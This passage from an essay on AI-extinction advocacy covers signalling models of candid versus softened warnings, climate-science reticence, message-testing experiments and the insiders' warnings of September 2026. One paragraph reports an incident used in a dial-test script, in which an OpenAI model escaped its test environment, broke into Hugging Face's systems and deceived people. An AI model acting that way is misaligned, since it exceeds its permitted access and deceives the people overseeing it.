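The ranges can be coarse. Suppose that, before the advocate speaks, the legislator considers every risk from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The advocate always wants the legislator to act as if the risk were 10 percentage points higher than it is, and for both, the harm from a wrong response grows with the square of the error. Then the advocate can send at most two believable messages, "below 30 percent" and "above 30 percent." The legislator responds to the first as if the risk were 15 percent and to the second as if it were 65 percent, the midpoints of the two ranges.

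The dividing line falls at 30 because an advocate who thinks the risk is exactly 30 wants a response suited to 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Neither that advocate nor anyone above or below the line gains by switching messages. If the advocate wanted only 5 extra points, three messages would be possible. At 25 extra points or more, the legislator could not learn anything from the message. The alarming message is vaguer than the reassuring one because it covers 70 points rather than 30. People known to favor strong action therefore have particular trouble conveying how alarmed they are.

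According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want exactly the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver can do no better than ignore the sender. An advocate who shares a legislator's goals therefore has good reason to make that clear before giving a number.

These results depend on lying having no downside for the speaker, and it usually has one. In its introduction, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end are models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify it. Advocates are somewhere in between. Nobody can check what probability an advocate privately assigns to extinction, but listeners can compare old essays and interviews with what the advocate says now, and many people dislike lying. Moderates most fear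 that a legislator who hears "80 percent" will stop inviting the speaker. The cheap-talk model leaves this out because it assumes a perfectly rational listener, who would never do that.

### What makes a warning believable

An advocate can support a warning with what economists call a costly signal, an act that would be foolish for anyone who didn't believe the warning. Soares, for example, has reportedly paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years, which costs him little if humanity is about to die out but a great deal if it isn't.

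Alexander cites Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause on leaving OpenAI although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon, who probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Suppose that one in a hundred researchers who put the risk of extinction at 80 percent would make such a sacrifice, but only one in two thousand of those who put it at 5 percent. If a legislator initially thought a researcher equally likely to belong to either group, seeing the researcher make the sacrifice should make the more worried group 20 times as likely and raise the legislator's estimate of the researcher's credence from 42.5 percent to about 76. But nearly everyone in both groups stays in their job, so seeing a researcher stay should lower the estimate only to 42.3 percent.

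A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that company insiders believe their own warnings and are not just marketing. He still sees no reason to believe them, because practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement strongly influenced by Yudkowsky's writing. If he is right, a hundred sincere warnings may come from a handful of arguments, and a legislator shouldn't count them as a hundred independent opinions. But a shared background doesn't make the warnings wrong, since people can learn an argument from a friend and still check it carefully.

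A record of accurate forecasts is better evidence of judgment. Suppose an advocate gives an 80 percent chance to each of ten unrelated developments in AI, and only two happen. A forecaster whose 80 percent estimates were reliable would do that badly less than once in ten thousand such sets. Listeners could therefore soon identify advocates who exaggerate to get action by checking their forecasts. But skill at predicting what AI systems will do next year may not carry over to predicting whether they will kill everyone.

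People also tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest. Bourgon made one when he told senators that the AI systems of 2023 posed no threat of extinction, which a campaigner trying only to alarm people would have left out. LeCun's lack of worry, by contrast, is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, though he may well be right. A warning from an AI executive seems to be the strongest example of a statement against interest, because companies don't normally announce that their product might kill people, but some critics say such warnings are good advertising for AI companies.

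### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising." OpenAI and Anthropic were planning trillion-dollar stock offerings, and companies worth that much need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful. He writes that if AI could wipe out civilization, it can surely handle your work emails. He says the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not," so his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying.

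Serazio's evidence from advertising doesn't support the claim that extinction warnings help sell AI very well. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes invite people to let AI organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, and talk of extinction seems an odd way to win over people who already dislike it. Investors may react differently, since they can profit from a powerful technology that frightens them, but he offers no evidence that the warnings raised any company's valuation.

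Alexander replied to charges of this kind six days later. Besides the hype theory, he describes the theory that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. He says the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies argue that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few large, well-connected firms. He calls all these theories "clearly false."

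Alexander first points out that experts with no company to promote are worried too, including many of the academics in the 2024 survey by Grace's team. Bengio turned to activism without having worked for a major AI company. This is strong evidence that the fear didn't start as marketing. It doesn't quite support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no comparable figures for company staff. Academics may also gain a little from working in a field that seems momentous.

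He also argues that company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, when he had no job in technology. At OpenAI in 2017, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley told executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" arms race and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

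The story makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares. It also shows that fear and commercial ambition were present in the same company from early on. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful had a reason both to fear it and to start AI companies. Their early statements show what they believed, but a company can still consider investors when it decides when and how loudly to repeat a sincere belief. Alexander therefore has a good answer to anyone who calls the warnings a plot, but he only partly answers Serazio, who is talking about the warnings' effect.

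The regulatory capture theory has supporters on the right and the left. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) explains that a company that can't get rid of a law may take control of the officials who enforce it. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (New Republic, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules.

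The best way to test this theory is to look at the policy someone requests. An expensive license could protect large companies from small competitors, and a slowdown might preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. An international halt would stop the largest developers first, so it would be a strange request from a company seeking a monopoly. MIRI requests such a halt, and it sells no AI. When advocates plainly state the policy they want, listeners can check it for self-interest, which they can't do with a vague call for "sensible rules."

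Honest people can also support rules that help incumbents. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. His complaint is about effects, so it could hold even if advocates are sincere. To rebut it, someone would have to show that a particular rule leaves room for competitors, or that it reduces the danger enough to justify the concentration.

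### Reticence among climate scientists

Climate science offers some evidence of what happens when many experts hold back together. Hansen (2007), a NASA climate scientist, describes in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* how he testified in a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked which glaciologists publicly agreed, and demanded, "Name one!" Hansen couldn't, although many had seemed deeply worried in conversations and emails. The court was like the legislator who hears the same mild message from everyone.

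Hansen thought scientists had learned to be cautious from what happened to colleagues who weren't. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several meters. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious researchers got more funding. After he published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his work.

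Hansen also recalled a conference in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. A participant told a reporter that most of those present would probably agree with him "if there were a secret ballot at this meeting." A friend from Hansen's hometown read the article, headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat," and concluded that Hansen had been wrong. AI researchers have something like a secret ballot in the surveys that Grace leads, where they can give a high estimate of the risk without facing a lawyer or a funder.

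Hansen didn't want every scientific body to speak as he did. He thought caution helped give the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, its authority. He asked for a separate, plainly written report on sea level by leading scientists. But his own figures show the risk of going further than the evidence. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimeter to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, which comes to about 5 meters by 2095. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time. In a discussion on the climate science blog RealClimate (2008), researchers called the figure hypothetical and objected to presenting an untested hypothesis as a supported theory.

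Hansen's more modest claim, of a 1-meter rise, has held up better. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarizes a study that found it may be necessary to plan for a rise of at least 1 meter this century, and that ice-sheet models may still underestimate the danger. So the lawyer's question was a poor way to judge whether Hansen was right about 1 meter, though other scientists had good reason to doubt his figure of 5 meters.

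Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues asked in *Climate change prediction* (2013) whether scientists had underestimated climate change in general. They reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements and found more underestimates than overestimates, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama." In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but satellites measured a rise of 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature projections were mostly about right, and the IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming.

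They attribute it mainly to the way scientists are trained. Scientists value restraint and demand stronger evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one, so a group of them can produce a mild report without anyone meaning to mislead. Fear of ridicule has the same effect. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell." A large Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

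Some of the restraint was more deliberate. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in IPCC reports. He thought the scientists were protecting their credibility, which is strategic moderation. But this is one scientist's account of other people's motives. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge that they looked at a small share of climate projections and that the underestimates may have several causes.

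The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a reasonable decision can lead to a misleading number. The IPCC didn't trust its models of how quickly ice sheets slide into the sea, so it assumed that the flow would stay about the same and projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100, with a warning about what it had left out. It could instead have published rough estimates from other methods or called its total a probable minimum. Several of the scientists involved still defend the choice as the best judgment possible at the time. Hansen complained that journalists reported the projection as good news because the numbers seemed lower than in the previous report.

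Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection was about 8 centimeters over thirty years, against an observed rise of 9 centimeters. The projection had underestimated the contribution of ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters. *Sea levels are rising as predicted*, an article on the same research, explains that a slight overestimate of how much the water would expand as it warmed partly offset this error. Later IPCC projections that left out changes in ice flow were unrealistically low. Gigafact's *Has the IPCC overestimated climate change impacts?* (2025) concludes that the middle of the IPCC's range has been very accurate but that its reports often understate the worst risks. A similar bias among AI researchers would matter more, because extinction is itself the worst risk. It would also be harder to find, because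 nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against measurements, as they can with sea level.

Summaries and news coverage can exaggerate scientists' findings. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, describes a 2026 analysis by Galiani and colleagues, who compared the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers and with news coverage. The policymakers' summaries made the findings sound more severe, by 4 to 13 percent of the largest shift possible on the researchers' scale, and the media added another 5 to 9 percent. Galiani and colleagues compared texts with each other, whereas Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what happened, so both can be right, and a newspaper reader may get an exaggerated account of a finding that was originally too mild.

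## What do experiments show about extinction messages?

Much of the dispute depends on guesses about how listeners will react. Moderates expect talk of extinction to put people off, and MIRI expects people to ignore anything milder. Since 2024, several teams of academics and campaigners have tested parts of these guesses by giving people different messages about AI and recording what they then believed, supported or did.

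### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics of extinction talk also worry that it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

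One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

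The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. The last column gives P values corrected for this.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
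| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The only hint of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which the larger Study 3 didn't repeat. Study 3 found a change of +0.11, with an uncorrected P value of 0.45. That implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. People still rated AI as more capable of immediate harms than of existential ones, even after five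 headlines about the latter.

This removes one possible reason for softening a warning, since an advocate who mentions extinction doesn't seem to make listeners care less about deepfakes. Existential risk narratives may still distract institutions, because a legislator with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among harms that a survey respondent could rate equally high. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, lists funding and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open.

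### A blunt speaker and a live audience

On March 11, 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a much stronger message than five headlines. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event.

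The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. This makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved from one range (40 to 60 percent) to the next (60 to 80). The mean rose by only about 6 points, to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. The less people already knew about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

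| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

MIRI would hope for this pattern, because its campaign is meant for people who haven't heard the argument. The fall among experts is weak evidence, since it comes from two people. The share of the audience who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73 to 85 percent.

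But the study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may include people who found the talk absurd and left early. Soares gave the talk and helped write the study, so he was not a neutral observer. Even so, only six of the 89 lowered their estimates, which counts against the idea that people stop listening when someone tells them that everyone may die.

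### Asking people which message would move them

A moderate can accept that people leave such a talk more worried and still doubt that they will act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass mobilization, and that campaigners should start with harms closer to people's lives. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation. Their two coauthors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

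An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message equally highly. It produced nearly 16,000 sets of choices, and each person saw each message three to four times on average.

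Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last overall. According to the abstract, extinction was the weakest theme "across all demographics," but it was second worst in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People didn't reject every message about mass death, since those about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

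The method ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure how well any of them works. One of the 18 would come first and another last whether all of them or none of them could get most people to sign a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Clumsy writing could likewise explain part of the extinction theme's poor score.

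People may also be wrong about what would move them. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomized trial run with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, in which advertisements for local events reached over 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements urgently told people to come and others politely invited them. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), people had said that polite messages would move them, but the urgent ones worked better. The trial varied the tone but not the severity of the warning, so it doesn't show that extinction messages would do better in practice than in surveys. It does give a reason to prefer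 studies that record what people do.

### Environmental harm at 100, extinction at 14

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial, published in March 2026, on how willing people were to act after reading about harms from AI. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, eleven in all. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. On the trial's 0-to-100 mobilization index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

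The index seems to score each harm relative to the others, since the best theme scores 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people acted. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek charitable money, Social Change Lab had planned to measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. A single mobilization score has to combine such measures, and it depends heavily on the choice of scale. Suppose that 25 percent of people sign a petition after reading about the worst theme and 28 percent after reading about the best. A scale that runs from the worst result to the best would score these themes 0 and 100, while one that shows each result as a percentage of the best would score them 89 and 100. The order of the scores is therefore more informative than the distances between them.

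The groups were also fairly small. If the researchers split participants evenly across the eleven harms, each group had about 315 people. With a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about 7 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. Harms near the middle of the index could easily change places in a second trial, but extinction's place at the bottom is more believable because it also ranked last in the Seismic Foundation's test, which used a different method in a different country.

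The studies agree much less about which milder message should replace the extinction warning. Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial, although people there raised job loss more readily on their own than any other harm. Environmental harm came first in the British trial but was not included in the American test.

In the same trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Perhaps people can picture how a weapon would kill them, but when told that "AI could cause human extinction" they have to work out how. MIRI's cinema advertisement has drawn a similar complaint, that it never explains why superintelligence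 would threaten anyone. If the missing explanation is the problem, advocates who speak bluntly about extinction might do better to explain how AI could cause it than to make a milder claim.

People were more likely to act if they felt angry, saw the harm as close to them or were concerned for others, but not if they felt anxious or fatalistic. These are correlations, because the researchers assigned participants harms, not emotions. People already inclined to protest may also be quicker to anger.

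Social Change Lab has ties to the climate movement. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, and several others as funders of the organization over the previous year. The list doesn't show who paid for this trial. Since environmental harm came first, some readers may suspect bias, though registering the analysis in advance leaves less room for it.

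The index also doesn't show which laws the signers would want, so it can't confirm or rule out Leicht's worry that recruits who join because of other harms will care only about those harms.

### Starting with the present and ending with extinction

An advocate who has more than one sentence can mention more than one harm. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds of research on longer scripts, in late July and mid-August. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages they like. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

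The script that worked with all four groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children. It then described a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and deceived people. Only after that did it discuss future catastrophes, including AI threatening humanity on its own. It ended with proposed laws, such as testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn off AI in a crisis.

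The first-round script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face incident, both groups found the future dangers much more plausible. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed something similar in Google searches for "AI regulation". These stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, but rose in August 2025, along with searches about suicide, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

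Starting with jobs and ending with extinction isn't strategic moderation if the speaker gets to extinction and says how likely it seems. Soares recommends something similar when he tells advocates to start from a claim they are sure of. But a speaker may run out of time after discussing jobs, and the legislator will have heard only the milder warning.

The evidence for the sequence is weak. Engagious gives no group sizes, and it didn't test the same material in the opposite order. Between rounds it also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it began to admit that the risks sounded like science fiction. The second round might have gone better because of either of these changes, or because the news had changed.

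Participants supported all six policies in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction. But none of the six is a halt, and MIRI thinks people have to understand the danger to support one. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them favored a binding international agreement, which is closer to what MIRI wants.

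### What fear has done in other campaigns

Research on frightening messages is much older than the debate about AI, and most of it concerns health. Trippenbach and colleagues use one strand of it to argue that people push away reminders of their own death, so a message as stark as "everyone dies" will catch their attention but then make them dismiss it. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that people respond to warnings about AI in these ways.

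The broader evidence on fear is more encouraging for blunt advocates. In *Appealing to fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher on these outcomes than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Messages worked better when they described a severe danger to which the audience was highly susceptible, as an extinction warning does.

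Frightening messages also worked better when they told people what they could do and that it would help. Showing that an action would help is harder with AI than with a disease, because a vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, while one person's letter to a senator almost certainly won't decide whether humanity survives. But fear worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, and signing a petition or writing a letter is a one-time action. An extinction warning that ends with a specific request might therefore do much better than the same warning without one. The studies of AI messages don't isolate this effect, because Engagious always ended its scripts with policies and the Seismic Foundation compared themes.

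Climate change is a closer comparison than most health risks because individuals can do little about it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions, mostly reading and writing tasks, in 63 countries. The full data, which *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes, cover 59,508 eligible participants whom 258 researchers recruited between July 2022 and July 2023. The best intervention depended on what the team measured:

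| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to people's own lives | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Sharing information on social media | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| A tedious task that earned real trees | None | no increase |

The interventions had small effects on belief and support for policy, mostly among people who weren't skeptical of climate change to begin with. Gloomy messages were by far the best at getting people to share something, which takes only a click. No intervention made people work harder to earn trees, and several reduced the number they earned.

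### Why the results seem to conflict

The climate experiment shows that a message can succeed on one outcome and fail on another, even with the same researchers and participants. The AI studies measured different outcomes in different people, so their rankings were very unlikely to match. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought AI could do, and the Harvard survey measured degrees of belief. The Seismic Foundation asked for predictions about action, while Social Change Lab recorded some action. Someone can accept that AI may kill everyone but see no point in signing a petition, or sign one about data centers without having thought about extinction.

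The studies also made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised concern compared with no message. The Seismic Foundation and Social Change Lab compared extinction with other harms and found that extinction messages did worse. These findings are compatible, since a message can be better than nothing and worse than the alternatives. Which comparison matters depends on the advocate's situation. A campaigner with room for one sentence on a poster has to pick one harm, and the second set of results suggests picking something other than extinction. A witness with an hour before a committee can discuss both jobs and extinction, and the Zurich experiments suggest that raising extinction won't weaken the point about jobs.

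Support for policy is a third outcome, and it can't be reliably inferred from concern or action. Most people in national polls already favor regulating AI, so even an excellent message can't raise that support much. Support for a halt has more room to grow, and a halt is the policy on which blunt and moderate advocates differ most. But the main results of these studies concern AI regulation in general or no policy at all. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about a petition for responsible AI development and about policies for governing AI, but their article focuses on the ratings of risk.

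Together, the experiments favor moderates on the narrow question of which harm to put first when asking the general public for a quick action. They do not support the stronger claim that talking about extinction alienates people. Talking about extinction did not lower overall concern about AI in any of the experiments.

### The missing comparison

All of these studies vary what the message is about. But an advocate can also soften a warning by leaving out the probability, asking for less or changing the tone, and the dispute between MIRI and its critics is mostly about the first two. None of the experiments compares a speaker who says "I think there is a 40 percent chance that AI kills everyone" with the same speaker saying "AI is a serious risk," so they can't show what a person loses or gains by being candid.

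A better experiment would start with advocates whose credences are really about 40 percent and who want an international halt but would also welcome a rule on reporting accidents. Each would record six short videos, combining three warnings with two requests:

| Warning | Request for a halt | Request for a reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I think there is a 40 percent chance that AI kills everyone" | Full candor | Candid warning, small request |
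| "AI is a serious risk" | Vague warning, large request | Vague warning, small request |
| "AI may help terrorists" | Milder harm, large request | Milder harm, small request |

The videos would contain only true statements, so the researchers would have to either leave out "about 5 percent," which these speakers don't believe, or find speakers who do. Using about ten advocates would keep the result from depending on one person's charm. Another group would watch a video on a different subject.

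The top row tests Soares's claim that listeners become suspicious when someone describes a mortal danger and then asks for something small. If he is right, support for the reporting rule should be lower after the 40 percent warning than after the vague one, or should at least rise less than support for the halt. The bottom row tests the approach of advocates who worry about extinction but talk about terrorism.

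Afterwards, participants would give their own estimate of the risk, guess the speaker's estimate and say how much they trusted the speaker. The guesses would show whether "a serious risk" misleads people. If listeners take it to mean 5 percent, softening has misled them about the speaker's view, but the vagueness has done little harm if they take it to mean 40. Everyone would then see the same two real petitions, one for a halt and one for a reporting rule, so the researchers could compare signatures across groups.

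Two studies show that it is practical to count petition signatures in an experiment. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and real petition signing in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two experiments with 17,950 responses. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded signatures on the website Change.org.

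The study would need to be about that large. Suppose 25 percent of people sign after the vague warning and 28 percent sign after the candid one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 3,400 people for each warning, or 10,200 for all three, plus the control group. If 30 percent signed after the candid warning, about 1,250 people per warning would be enough. Soares's mismatch is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, which takes roughly four times as many people to detect as a single difference of the same size.

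A few weeks later, the researchers could show half of the participants a dated statement of the speaker's full beliefs, then ask everyone again how much they trusted the speaker. Participants who had heard only about terrorists would learn that the speaker had been far more worried about something else. If their trust fell sharply, moderates could lose the credibility they had built as soon as somebody looked up their essays. If it hardly changed, the risk of being found out would be a weak argument for candor.

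An experiment like this still wouldn't show what happens when people hear the same warning for ten years, or how legislators react. Legislators are hard to study because they are busy and there are few of them. The consultancy Teneo polled 102 members of Parliament for *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026), a study of arguments about AI in Britain. If researchers split that many legislators between a candid message and a softened one, they could reliably detect a difference in support only if it were about 28 percentage points or larger.

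## What followed the insiders' warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026, several people who worked at the leading AI companies warned the public that the technology might kill everyone, speaking about as bluntly as MIRI wants such warnings to be. Their warnings spread further than any earlier ones, and pollsters were surveying Americans within a week. This was the largest real-world test of blunt warnings so far, but it had no control group, and the public had already heard months of alarming news about AI.

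### Six days in September

On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces the central claim, that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that a later post suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

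Coxon told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. This is milder than his statement on X that neither company was acting responsibly.

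Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon on X about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in the posts' identification numbers. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for superintelligence that was clearly on track, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

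Others followed with statements of their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." Paul Christiano wrote that recent progress had led him to see a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for "extreme caution" without giving a probability.

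The US government was less receptive. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop." When a reporter asked President Trump about extinction on September 11, he said he had no concerns about it, only about what would happen if America didn't win at AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that he later blamed "very negative forces" for the fears and then began to call them a hoax.

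On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him."

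paddo compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon was willing to consider a ban and thought no private company should start the final stage of AI development on its own authority. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and left Anthropic to decide its own speed while outside evaluators watched. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing."

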